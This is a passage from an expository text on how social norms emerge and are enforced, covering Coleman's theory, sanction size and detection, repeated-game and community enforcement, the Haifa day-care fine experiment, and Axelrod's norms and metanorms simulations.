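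A set of disjoint norms may benefit everyone even if each norm alone harms its target. Suppose that only one of the four people smokes, but another plays loud music, the third keeps a noisy dog and the fourth lights bonfires. Each habit is worth 5 to its owner and reduces the welfare of each of the others by 3. A norm against only one habit makes its target worse off, but with norms against all four, each person loses 5 and gains 9. The smoker might reasonably accept all four norms after rejecting the smoking ban alone, but he would want to check that the others really had these habits.

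### Coleman's measure of efficiency

In the passages that Tajima cites, Coleman defines a social equilibrium as a state in which no further exchange would better serve the interests of both parties. He calls this state optimal in a relative sense, meaning that no other arrangement would satisfy people more given the initial distribution of control and interests. People can reach this optimum by exchange if their actions have no externalities. Otherwise, exchange may fall short, and a norm can sometimes help the group reach the optimum.

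This optimum depends on what people controlled to begin with. Suppose the smoker starts with the right to smoke, and his neighbours dislike the smoke as much as before but have only 1 each to spend. They can offer him 3 at most, and he wants 5, so he goes on smoking. No exchange remains that both sides would accept, so the outcome is optimal relative to that starting point. Now suppose the same neighbours, whom smoke would harm just as much, start with the right to clean air. The smoker can't afford to buy it from them, so nobody smokes, and this outcome is also optimal relative to its starting point.

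People who control much of what others want can do more to get their way. A smoker who owns the building and sets the rents has more bargaining power than his tenants, and Coleman's standard takes that advantage as given. Kappelhoff, in *Die Auflösung des Sozialen*, objects that Coleman reduces rights and norms to a balance of interests based on power. *Rechte und Normen als soziale Tatsache* disputes the view, which it attributes to Coleman, that the ethical question of how rights ought to be distributed cannot be answered.

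Coleman criticises theories that start from norms because they give us no way to evaluate a society, so we cannot use them to distinguish Germany under Hitler from Switzerland. His own notion of an optimum has a similar problem. We cannot use it to criticise a distribution of rights, because it measures every outcome from the distribution that already exists. A society in which a few people hold nearly all the rights could therefore count as optimal if its members have no mutually acceptable exchanges left to make.

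Coleman's standard is more useful for prediction. If norms follow the interests of people with the power to establish them, we should expect rules that suit landlords in buildings where landlords have that power, and we can predict this without approving of the rules.

### Norms that harm outsiders and the weak

Under the first principle, demand for a norm depends on the harm an action does to others, not on how much the action is worth to the person who performs it. Demand for a norm is therefore poor evidence that the norm would be efficient. If smoking were worth 12 to the man on the terrace, his neighbours would still lose 9 and want a norm against it, although a ban would now reduce the total by 3.

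Even a conjoint norm can be inefficient. Coleman accepts that in a homogeneous group such a norm may benefit or harm every member. Suppose that in the public goods game each token in the project now pays only 0.2 to each player. If a norm makes everyone contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and pays 16 to each player, who would have had 20 by keeping their own. Players who understood the game would not want this norm, but a group might have inherited it from a time when the project paid better.

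Hechter and Opp report that critics find the theory "too rosy" because it fails to predict the duel, the feud and the vendetta. Duellists were prepared to die to save their honour. Men as a group might have been better off if nobody duelled, but a man who alone refused a challenge faced disgrace, so the norm may have created a dilemma instead of solving one. The critics also call the theory "too bloodless" because it leaves out the emotions that give norms their hold on people. The duel is an example of that hold.

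In *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (1996), the legal scholar Eric Posner describes a well-known hypothesis that efficient norms emerge in close-knit groups if the members are well informed and similarly endowed and their cooperation doesn't harm anyone else. These conditions are demanding, and norms can be inefficient where any of them fails.

Harm to outsiders is perhaps the easiest failure to overlook, because the group's members may all be pleased with their norm. For example, members of a trade might maintain a norm against telling customers about one another's mistakes. This protects everyone in the trade, but the customers, who have no say in the norm, bear the harm from the mistakes. The norm is conjoint within the trade but very harmful to outsiders, much like the price agreements between firms that Ullmann-Margalit thought the law was right to prevent.

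Inequality within a group causes a different problem, since the strongest members can shape a norm or decide when it applies. Hechter and Opp describe Michael Hechter and Elizabeth Borland's study of national self-determination, the norm that citizens have a right to choose their government and determine their collective identity. States have mostly applied this norm to overseas colonies and seldom to minorities within existing countries. Hechter and Borland argue that it is ambiguous enough for the most powerful states to use it for their strategic purposes.

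These problems bear on whether courts should enforce the norms of apparently efficient groups as law or insist that people use formal legal procedures, a question Posner also describes. A judge who enforces a trade's customs because its members are happy with them may be enforcing them against customers who dislike them.

### Harms without norms and norms without harms

Studies of particular norms give the theory some support. Hechter and Opp summarise Gary Alan Fine's work on a mushroom society in Minnesota, whose members compete for mushrooms because a mushroom one person picks is lost to the others. Members also want to stay on good terms, and a norm restraining collection emerged from these conflicting interests. Christine Horne compared two explanations of norms about women's sexual behaviour in parts of Africa. One was that norms ratify what people already do, and the other was that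 they arise to deal with externalities. She concluded that externalities better explained why the norms differed so much between places.

Opp doubts that every externality leads to a demand for a norm. People put up with some noise from their neighbours, and with crying children and ringing phones on trains. Sometimes a norm even requires them to. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for example, has ruled that people may practise the trumpet at home to some extent. Opp proposes that people want a norm only when an externality exceeds some threshold.

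The size of the harm is probably only part of the explanation. A baby's crying can be louder than a phone and last much longer, yet passengers tend to be more forgiving of it. Parents can't easily stop a baby from crying, so a norm against it would burden them heavily and bring little extra quiet. This suggests that people sometimes weigh the target's interests as well as their own, which the first principle doesn't require.

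Opp also objects that some norms arise without any externality. His examples include table manners, which lower classes copy from higher ones, and special words that groups adopt to be different. Fashions can also become norms, although the firms that create them mainly want to sell clothes. He concludes that Coleman's theory should be explicitly restricted to cases where there are externalities.

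To test Coleman's theory, researchers need to find a harm that people would notice without the norm, such as smoke in their eyes. A defender of Coleman might count other diners' disgust as an externality of bad table manners. Tajima reads him similarly, treating approval and disapproval as special externalities that can affect people outside the group in which the action takes place. But if disapproval counts, every norm has an externality, since somebody always disapproves when people break it, and the theory no longer rules anything out. The norm also often causes the disgust, because many diners would not mind an elbow on the table if they had not first learnt the rule against it.

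Opp's later paper, *How to integrate theories of norm emergence* (2026), combines Coleman's theory with that of the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied how ranchers and their neighbours in a rural Californian county dealt with stray cattle. Opp defines norms as statements about what people ought to do. In his new theory, some norms arise from externalities, as Coleman said, while others are signals by which people express their distinctiveness and their commitment to a group, as in the Hells Angels motorcycle club. A rule about what members wear can be such a signal even if wearing something else would harm nobody.

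Coleman thought close social relationships made norms easier to enforce. The new theory also adds the steps by which these relationships lead to norms. Opp takes several of these steps, including transaction costs and cooperation, from Ellickson. For instance, neighbours who see each other every day can complain over the fence, while strangers would first have to find out whom to complain to.

Opp adds another condition from Ellickson's research, "overarching norms". If people already accept a general rule that neighbours should cooperate, they may find it easier to agree on a particular rule about cattle or smoke. This helps explain how a group gets a new norm, but it assumes the group already has a more general one, whose origin also needs explaining. Opp calls his theory a first attempt and says nobody yet knows which of the existing theories of norm emergence is best.

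## How large and how certain a sanction must be

A group that agrees on a norm still has to give its members a reason to follow it. If that reason is a penalty, the payoffs of the game determine how large the penalty must be.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose that anyone who defects in the two-person game loses *s* units of payoff, whatever the other player does. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the payoffs become:

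| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *s* |
| **Row defects** | 4 − *s*, 0 | 2 − *s*, 2 − *s* |

Without the penalty, Row gains T − R = 1 by defecting on a cooperator and P − S = 2 by defecting on a defector. The penalty makes cooperation dominant only if it exceeds both gains, so *s* must be more than 2. If *s* is less than 1, defection is still dominant, and the players keep defecting and also incur the penalty.

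When the penalty *s* is between 1 and 2, Row does best to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect if Column defects. The game then has two equilibria, as it does when players have Bicchieri's conditional preferences, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *x*, cooperating is worth 3*x* to her and defecting is worth 2*x* + 2 − *s*, so she should cooperate if *x* is more than 2 − *s*. She has to be over 90 per cent sure that Column will cooperate if the penalty is 1.1, but only over 10 per cent sure if it is 1.9. Players who distrust each other can end up worse off than if there were no penalty. When *s* is 1.5, mutual defection leaves each with 0.5 instead of 2, unless the penalty is a fine and they get the money back in some form.

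In some dilemmas, a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the penalty for defecting is 1.5, between these two gains, defecting against a cooperator pays 3.5, still more than 3, but mutual defection pays −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating alone. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If they settle into a stable pattern, one defects and gets 3.5 while the other cooperates and gets 0. The cooperator would have been better off without the penalty, because both would have defected and got 1.

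In the public goods game, a player gains 0.6 by withholding a token, whatever the others do. A penalty of more than 0.6 per withheld token therefore makes full contribution dominant, and with a smaller penalty the best choice is still to contribute nothing. A player's best choice doesn't depend on what they expect the others to do, whatever the size of the penalty.

This penalty is only half the harm, since each withheld token reduces the others' combined payoff by 1.2. A tax of the kind Pigou proposed would charge the full 1.2, but the smaller penalty is enough because nobody gains more than 0.6 by withholding. A penalty can also be too large. A penalty of 20 would stop the smoker on the terrace even if smoking were worth 12 to him and the harm to his neighbours were only 9. Richard Posner and Eric Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, call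 this overdeterrence. They add that penalties should be proportionate to one another. For example, parents shouldn't make a child feel as guilty about not brushing her teeth as about shoplifting.

### Detection and mistakes

Groups miss some violations and sometimes penalise people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a group penalises a violator with probability *p* and a complier, by mistake, with probability *q*. Someone who violates the norm expects to lose *ps*, and someone who complies expects to lose *qs*. If violating brings a gain of *g*, complying is the better choice when

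*s*(*p* − *q*) > *g*.

Suppose a person gains 2 by violating the norm, the larger of the two temptations in the original game. If the group catches every violator and never penalises a complier, the penalty has to exceed 2. If it catches only half of violators, the penalty has to exceed 4. If it also penalises a tenth of compliers, *p* − *q* is 0.4 and the penalty has to exceed 5. If it penalises compliers as often as violators, no penalty will work, because a person's chance of being penalised is the same whether or not they comply.

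A group with poor information can compensate with a heavier penalty, but compliers then lose more from each mistake. With a penalty of 5 and *q* = 0.1, each complier expects to lose 0.5 a game, which is half of what mutual cooperation gains them over mutual defection. If *q* rises to 0.3 and the group catches half of all violators, the penalty has to exceed 10, and compliers expect to lose at least 3, which is everything they get from cooperating. They would do better without the norm, when they would all defect and get 2 each. At that detection rate, the norm leaves the group's members better off only if *q* is below one sixth.

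In these calculations, a small chance of a heavy penalty is equivalent to a large chance of a light one, but people may respond to the two differently. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a general finding in psychology that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate. If so, doubling a penalty may not compensate for catching half as many violators.

### Repetition as a penalty

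Nash saw that two people who expect to keep playing can each threaten to answer a defection by defecting forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Bendor and Swistak explain that δ can reflect how much the players care about the future, how likely they are to meet again, or both.

A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

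δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs, the threshold for δ is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, at which cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 12.

Retaliation makes the defector lose 1 in every later round, because R − P = 1. The present value of these losses is δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 4 when δ is 0.8. Repetition makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium if this value is at least as large as the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

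The argument fails if everybody knows which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider a way out, in which cooperating gradually changes how players see the game and makes defection less attractive to them. Players may then be willing to cooperate in the late rounds, which gives them something to lose by defecting early.

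Retaliation also has to be believable. Engert points out in *Norms, Rationality, and Communication* that once Row has cheated, nothing Column does can change that round. If Row promises to cooperate from now on, Column may prefer to accept, and if Row foresees this, the threat of retaliation won't deter her. Engert argues that players can't work out from rationality alone what to expect after an offence, and that norms give them shared expectations.

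### Enforcement among strangers

Many exchanges take place between people who will never meet again or wouldn't recognise each other if they did. Michihiro Kandori studied such exchanges in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, as Pei (2023) presents it in *Lecture 16*, members of a community play a prisoner's dilemma each round with a randomly chosen partner. Players see only what happens in their own games and never learn who their partners are.

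They can still cooperate by following what Kandori calls a contagion strategy. Each player cooperates until seeing a defection, then defects against everyone. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that each defection spreads the news that somebody has cheated. In a community of four, suppose Ann cheats Bob in the first round. With probability two-thirds, Ann and Bob meet the other two in the second round and defect on them, so nobody cooperates in the third. The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so in a community of a thousand the news takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. If players care enough about the future, the prospect of eventual collapse deters Ann from cheating.

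The strategy requires very little information, but it punishes people who have done nothing wrong, and carrying it out can be against a player's interest. If Bob realises that Ann is the only defector so far, he may prefer to go on cooperating, because defecting would speed up a collapse that will hurt him. Kandori showed that players will defect as the strategy requires if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Pei notes that the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows, and that a single mistake destroys cooperation.

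Another economist, Glenn Ellison, found a remedy in 1994. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, which determines whether the whole community goes back to cooperating. Because this amnesty might come, Bob gains less by slowing the collapse, so he becomes willing to punish. The amnesty also lets the community recover from an occasional mistake. Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players could cooperate even without the random number. But if some members always defect, an amnesty may not restore cooperation, because a player who suspects that there are many of them has little reason to cooperate again.

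A community with more information can target its punishment better. Kandori also considered people who carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates systematically. A trader who sees that a stranger has lost his licence can refuse to deal with him and keep cooperating with everyone else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, similarly contrast small groups, whose members can see who cheated and punish or exclude that person, with large groups that have less information, where cooperation may depend on contagion.

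### Stable norms that do harm

Kandori proved that a community with suitable labels can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, because the first was widely known in the field before anyone published it. In the two-person game, each player can guarantee an average payoff of 2 by always defecting. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives both more than that.

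Such a pattern may be wasteful or unequal. Suppose the players alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round of mutual defection. Each averages 2.5, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but each will keep to the pattern if breaking it means defection forever. Or suppose Row must always cooperate while Column may defect in every fourth round. Row then averages 2.25 and Column 3.25. Row has reason to resent this rule, but if she breaks it, mutual defection follows and she gets only 2 a round.

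Penalties can also support rules that benefit nobody, because a penalty only has to exceed what a person gains by breaking the rule. A rule that everyone must burn five tokens would hold if violators were certain to lose more than five. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Duelling is a likely example, since the threat of disgrace could sustain it whether or not it benefited anyone.

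Bendor and Swistak studied populations in which people gradually adopt the strategies that bring higher payoffs. They proved that stable conduct requires norms under which people punish offences against others as well as against themselves. Some of these stable norms are Pareto-inefficient, but efficient norms are more robust, so a population tends to drift towards them in the long run. This partly supports the idea that norms exist because they benefit the group, though a group can be stuck with an inefficient norm for a long time. A norm's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is efficient.

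### What different sanctions cost

A sanction can be large enough to deter people and still be impractical, because imposing it is too burdensome or requires information that nobody has. Posner and Rasmusen classify sanctions partly by who must act and who must have information. The table applies these criteria to five kinds of sanction.

| Sanction | Cost of applying it | Who has to know what the person did |
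|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the victim | The victim's effort, and perhaps a lost relationship | The victim |
| Exclusion by the group | What members lose by not dealing with the offender | Many members of the group |
| Loss of reputation | Often nothing, since people avoid a bad partner for their own sake | Possible future partners |
| Guilt | Moral education in advance | Only the offender |
| Reward | A payment, favour or word of thanks for each person who complies | Whoever gives the reward |

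A reward for cooperating changes people's incentives in the same way as a penalty for defecting. In the public goods game, a reward of more than 0.6 per token would make everyone contribute. The group would then need more than 48 tokens a round to reward 80 contributed tokens, whereas applying a penalty that nobody incurs takes none. Rewards therefore use few resources when few people comply, as penalties do when few people violate. Praise is an exception, because a group can give it to everybody with few resources.

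Exclusion can be severe. Suppose three players contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and the three expel him. His payoff falls from 44 tokens to 20, while theirs stays at 24, provided that each token contributed still returns 0.4 to everyone who remains. If he would have reformed, they each lose the 8 extra tokens his contribution would have brought them. Exclusion also depends on many people knowing about the offence. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of not inviting a divorced man to dinner, which has little effect if half the neighbourhood hasn't heard about the divorce.

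Loss of reputation needs no such coordination. An employer who refuses to hire a known thief protects herself, so imposing the sanction saves her money. But the size of the sanction depends on what people infer from the offence rather than on the harm it did. Engert asks whether we expect murder from a shoplifter, and whether someone who cheated one person will cheat another in a different kind of business. Groups answer such questions differently, so an offence that ruins someone in one group may barely affect someone in another.

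Disapproval, unlike guilt, depends on the offender's beliefs about what others think. McAdams and Rasmusen note that people can avoid disapproval by misbehaving in secret and can win esteem by fooling others. Like any penalty, a given amount of guilt deters fewer people as the material gain from violating the norm grows.

People who feel guilty about breaking a norm have internalised it, meaning that they hold themselves to it without outside pressure. Posner and Rasmusen show why someone might want to feel such guilt with the example of a daughter looking for a job. The job is worth 40 to her, and her work is worth 50 to the employer, who gains 10 after paying her. Once hired, she could steal 30 without getting caught, leaving the employer with a loss of 20. If her guilt would outweigh the 30, she won't steal, so the employer hires her and both gain. If it wouldn't, she would steal, so the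 employer doesn't hire her and she gets nothing.

The daughter benefits from her conscience without ever feeling guilty. This partly answers Piper's objection that selfish people have no reason to want a sense of honour, because they do have one if others can recognise honourable people and prefer to deal with them. The employer can judge the daughter's character from her school record and references. A soldier whose partner is already at the gun gets no such advantage. Posner and Rasmusen also observe that parents who want what is best for their child might prefer to teach her shame, since a child who fears only exposure can still gain by breaking a norm in secret.

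### The day-care fines

A penalty can weaken people's other reasons for complying, so adding one does not always increase the total pressure to comply. Gneezy and Rustichini tested the effect of a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract specified no penalty for lateness.

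The study lasted twenty weeks. For the first four, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six centres, chosen at random, and left the other four as a control group. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A notice at the beginning of the seventeenth week cancelled the fine. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

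| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres with no fine** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* listed another fined centre, where the average barely changed under the fine, from 6.25 to 6.3, and fell to 5 afterwards. The published article leaves out two centres because their records were incomplete. Including the draft's extra centre would lower the fined group's averages to about 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8 before, during and after the fine, which is still a large increase.

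Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that the fine gave parents information about how severely the centre would punish lateness. Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a father, but he fears a 2 per cent chance that the centre will expel his child, which he would pay 1,000 shekels to avoid. His expected loss is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. If the fine convinces him that 10 shekels is the worst that can happen, he comes late, and he has no reason to become more careful when the fine ends.

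The other explanation is that the fine replaced an obligation with a price. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they wanted without guilt. The price was also low, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, this account must also assume that people who have come to see something as a commodity keep seeing it that way. As some support for this explanation, the researchers cite another of their experiments, in which people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people offered no payment per answer. They conclude that their evidence can't rule out either explanation.

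The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had less reason to think they were buying extra time, or that a small payment was the worst penalty they faced.

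Before the fines, parents in Asnières were late on about 0.6 per cent of occasions, compared with nearly 5 per cent at the six centres in Haifa. The French figures come from one town in successive years, without a control group, so something other than the fine may have contributed to the fall in lateness.

Introducing a sanction can also lead people to think that others are unwilling to cooperate. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues on games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which this effect could reduce cooperation substantially, especially if the players had trusted one another to begin with.

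## Who bears the cost of enforcing a norm

In the calculations so far, penalties fell on violators automatically. In real groups, somebody usually has to notice the violation and confront the offender, which takes effort and may end a friendship or start a fight. In a passage that Opp quotes, Coleman illustrates this difficulty with Aesop's fable of the mice in council. A cat is slowly killing off a community of mice, and they meet to decide what to do. A bell around the cat's neck would warn them when she was coming, but no mouse is willing to put it there.

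Everyone gains when somebody sanctions a violator, but each person would prefer to leave the sanctioning to others. The mice in the fable of belling the cat face the same problem, since the bell would protect them all but each would rather another mouse took the risk of attaching it. This is called the second-order free-rider problem because people free ride on the enforcement of a rule that was itself meant to stop free riding. Price (2002) describes punishment as a public good in its own right and points out that people who leave it to others should end up better off than those who punish.

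### What an enforcer gains

Suppose that in the four-player public goods game Ann, Bob and Cara each contribute all 20 of their tokens and Dan keeps his. They earn 24 each and he earns 44. As before, deterring him takes a penalty of more than 0.6 for each token he keeps, or more than 12 in all. Suppose also that after each round the players can spend tokens to reduce one another's earnings, which experimenters call peer punishment, and that each token spent removes three. Spending four tokens would cut Dan's earnings by 12, leaving him indifferent between contributing and keeping his tokens. Spending five would cut them by 15, which is enough to deter him.

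If Ann spends the five tokens, she finishes the round with 19 and Dan finishes with 29. If Dan then contributes because he expects the same treatment again, everyone earns 32 in the next round. Ann has gained 8 for her 5 tokens, while Bob and Cara have gained 8 each for nothing. These are Ann's total earnings over the two rounds:

| | Bob or Cara punishes Dan | Neither Bob nor Cara punishes Dan |
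|---|---|---|
| **Ann punishes Dan** | 51 | 51 |
| **Ann does not punish Dan** | 56 | 48 |

Ann would rather punish Dan herself than let him carry on, but she would most like someone else to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. It is milder than a prisoner's dilemma because leaving Dan alone is not Ann's best choice when no one else will punish him, but all three may still wait for one another to act.

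If Ann, Bob and Cara can't coordinate and all punish with the same probability, we can work out how often nobody punishes Dan. Punishing him gains Ann 3 for certain. Waiting gains her 8, unless Bob and Cara both wait too. The two options are equally good when the chance that Bob and Cara both wait is five eighths, which means that each player punishes about 21 per cent of the time. Dan then goes unpunished in 49 per cent of cases. With a hundred contributors instead of three, each still gaining 8 if Dan reforms, the figure rises to 62 per cent.

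The problem is worse when punishment is less efficient. If each token spent removed only one of Dan's, Ann would need to spend 13 tokens to deter him and would get back only 8 in the next round. The three contributors would gain 24 between them, so as a group they would still benefit from spending 13 to punish him, but none of them would do so alone.

Ann's calculation also depends on how many more times she will meet Dan. With one round to go, she should spend the five tokens only if she thinks the chance that he will reform is above 62.5 per cent, but a much smaller chance would be enough with ten rounds to go. Price notes that people who punish a stranger they never see again are unlikely to recover their losses through his better behaviour.

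### Friends, small sanctions and zeal

Coleman takes up the problem in chapter 11 of his book. His second principle is that people are likely to sanction when members of the group have close social relationships. If Ann, Bob and Cara are friends, Bob and Cara can thank Ann for dealing with Dan. Suppose each gives her approval that she values at 3 tokens. Punishing Dan is then worth 57 tokens to her, more than the 56 she would get by leaving it to somebody else. Bob and Cara could free ride again by withholding their thanks, but thanking her takes so little effort that they have hardly any reason to.

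Friends can also share the work. Coleman contrasts "heroic" sanctioning, in which one person takes on the whole task, with "incremental" sanctioning, in which many people each do a little. Neighbours can easily share the work of giving someone the cold shoulder, but it is hard for mice to share the job of hanging a bell on a cat. If Ann, Bob and Cara each spend 2 tokens, Dan loses 18. If Cara drops out, he loses only 12, which isn't quite enough to deter him. She would save 2 tokens but lose the 8 she would have gained from his reform, so she has a good reason to pay her share if she expects the others to pay theirs.

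This works because the three spend only just enough. If they spent 3 tokens each, any one could drop out and Dan would still lose 18. Members of a larger group with a comfortable margin are therefore tempted to drop out, but without any margin, enforcement fails as soon as one member is ill or away.

Small sanctions can work even when they cost the offender no money. *What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012) describes an experiment in which disapproval led people to cooperate in a social dilemma, as financial penalties did. Once people could no longer sanction each other, cooperation fell less among those who had faced disapproval than among those who had faced financial penalties. If this holds generally, a group of friends may not need to keep expressing disapproval indefinitely.

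The conditions that tempt people to free ride also give others a reason to encourage them to contribute. Coleman calls the result "zeal". Each of the others gains 8 when Dan contributes, so all three have a reason to praise him. Enough praise can lead people to do too much. For example, a footballer whose team-mates admire courage may play on with an injury and then miss the rest of the season.

### When friends discourage contributions

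Opp suggests that sanctioning increases with the closeness of a relationship up to a point and then declines. People may tolerate behaviour in a close friend that they would rebuke in an acquaintance, and they may fear that a friend will retaliate more strongly. For example, Ann might scold a neighbour for leaving rubbish on the stairs but say nothing if her sister did it.

Friends may also reward one another for *not* contributing. Opp gives the example of a demonstration that people expect the police to crush. A group of friends may all support the cause, but they don't want one another to get hurt, so they will probably approve of anyone who stays at home. He makes the same point about hopeless causes, imagining an initiative to make Venice's city government pay every student €2,000. Pressing a friend to give time and money to it would probably end the friendship.

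Similarly, approaching the cat might kill a mouse, so other mice who care about her may be relieved if she refuses. Coleman's principle therefore fits norms that require modest sacrifices better than norms that require heroic ones, even though a group may need the heroic ones more.

Opp also suggests that relationships among the beneficiaries help, but that a network that includes the targets as well should work better, because non-smokers can put more pressure on a smoker they know. In Opp's view, networks also help more when people can see what others do. For example, smoking on a terrace is obvious, but few people know whether their neighbours separate their rubbish.

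Opp also complains that Coleman explains sanctioning rather than norms. People may reward or punish behaviour first and develop a rule about it later, they may adopt the rule first and sanction people because of it, or close relationships may produce both. Opp leaves the choice between these models to future research. The choice matters for the second-order problem because a group needs fewer rewards to get people to rebuke offenders if they already feel they ought to.

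Friends can even enforce a norm against the common good. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) reports computer simulations in which group members receive individual incentives to contribute and also influence one another. The outcome depends largely on whether the incentives are rival, meaning that one member's reward comes at another's expense. Suppose a firm gives a bonus only to its best salesperson. Everyone in the office benefits if the firm does well, but each hard worker also reduces the others' chance of the bonus. The salespeople may then disapprove of hard work, and a close-knit office will enforce this norm better than a divided one.

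According to a companion analysis, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, the usual effects of cohesion and second-order free riding may reverse in such conditions. The firm would be better off if the salespeople didn't bother to scold one another for working hard.

### A test on Wikipedia

Piskorski and Gorbatâi (2017), in *Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism*, looked for Coleman's mechanism among Wikipedia's volunteer editors. They studied dense networks, in which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. As they read Coleman, such networks give people more opportunities to reward those who punish violations, so more people punish and fewer violate the norm.

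Wikipedia suits this test because its articles have a public edit history. One editor can undo another's contribution, and a third can restore it. The researchers treated unwarranted undoing as the violation and the third editor's intervention as the punishment, and they also tracked rewards for the editors who intervened. Their findings were broadly consistent with Coleman's mechanism. Opp lists many theoretical discussions of Coleman's theory but called this the only rigorous empirical study of it.

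The researchers did not assign editors to networks at random. Editors who work closely together may agree with one another more, and so have less reason to undo one another's work. Tracking rewards and punishments separately helps with this problem, because agreement alone would explain why violations are rare but not why people reward those who punish violations. The sanction, restoring a deleted paragraph, also takes only a few clicks, so the study is better evidence about incremental sanctions than about heroic ones.

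### Axelrod's norms game

Opp thinks Coleman's theory should also cover sanctions against people who fail to sanction. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already simulated such sanctions on a computer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He began with a simpler norms game without them.

Twenty players each get four opportunities to defect, for instance by cheating in an exam. A player who defects gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Before each decision, the player learns the chance, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given person will see the defection. Anyone who sees it may punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2.

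Each player's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, each of which can take eight values from 0 to 1. A player defects when the chance of being seen is lower than the player's boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that the player will punish a defection he or she sees. Axelrod describes a player called Lee, who had a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7. Lee gained 3 points by defecting once, but lost 9 when another player punished him. He lost 36 more points because the others defected 36 times, and another 18 by punishing nine of those defections, which left him with a score of −60.

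After four rounds, the computer creates a new generation. Players who scored well above average leave two copies of their strategy, players who scored well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations occasionally introduce new strategies. Axelrod thinks of this process mainly as people imitating others who do better, not as biological reproduction.

He ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three different results. In one run, the players ended up moderately vengeful and hardly ever defected. In two, they had little boldness or vengefulness. In the other two, they were very bold and almost never punished anyone.

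Axelrod explains these results as stages of a single process. Boldness falls first, because defecting is dangerous while many players are vengeful. If everyone's vengefulness is one half and each of the other 19 players has a one in ten chance of seeing a defection, the defector gains 3 and expects to lose about 8.6 from punishment. Vengefulness falls next, because the punisher loses 2 each time and gains nothing directly. Once hardly anyone punishes, boldness becomes advantageous again and the norm collapses.

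### Metanorms

A metanorm requires people to sanction those who fail to sanction violators. It can protect a murderous norm as easily as a useful one. In Axelrod's main example, a white mob in Texas in 1930 burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. When an onlooker remarked that it was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle and broke several of his teeth.

In Axelrod's metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and does nothing may also lose 9, if another player notices and punishes him. The chance of noticing is the same as for the original defection, and the punisher loses 2 in either case. In all five runs, vengefulness rose to a high level, boldness fell, and the norm held for the full 100 generations. However, the norm collapses as before if the population doesn't start with enough vengeful players.

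The result also depends on the assumption that each player is exactly as ready to punish silence as defection. Without this link, players could raise their payoffs by continuing to punish defectors but no longer punishing those who stay silent. Once enough of them did that, nobody would have a reason to punish defectors either. Axelrod guessed that in real people, anger at defectors goes together with anger at those who stay silent, but he called this speculative.

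Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was in place in almost every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later.

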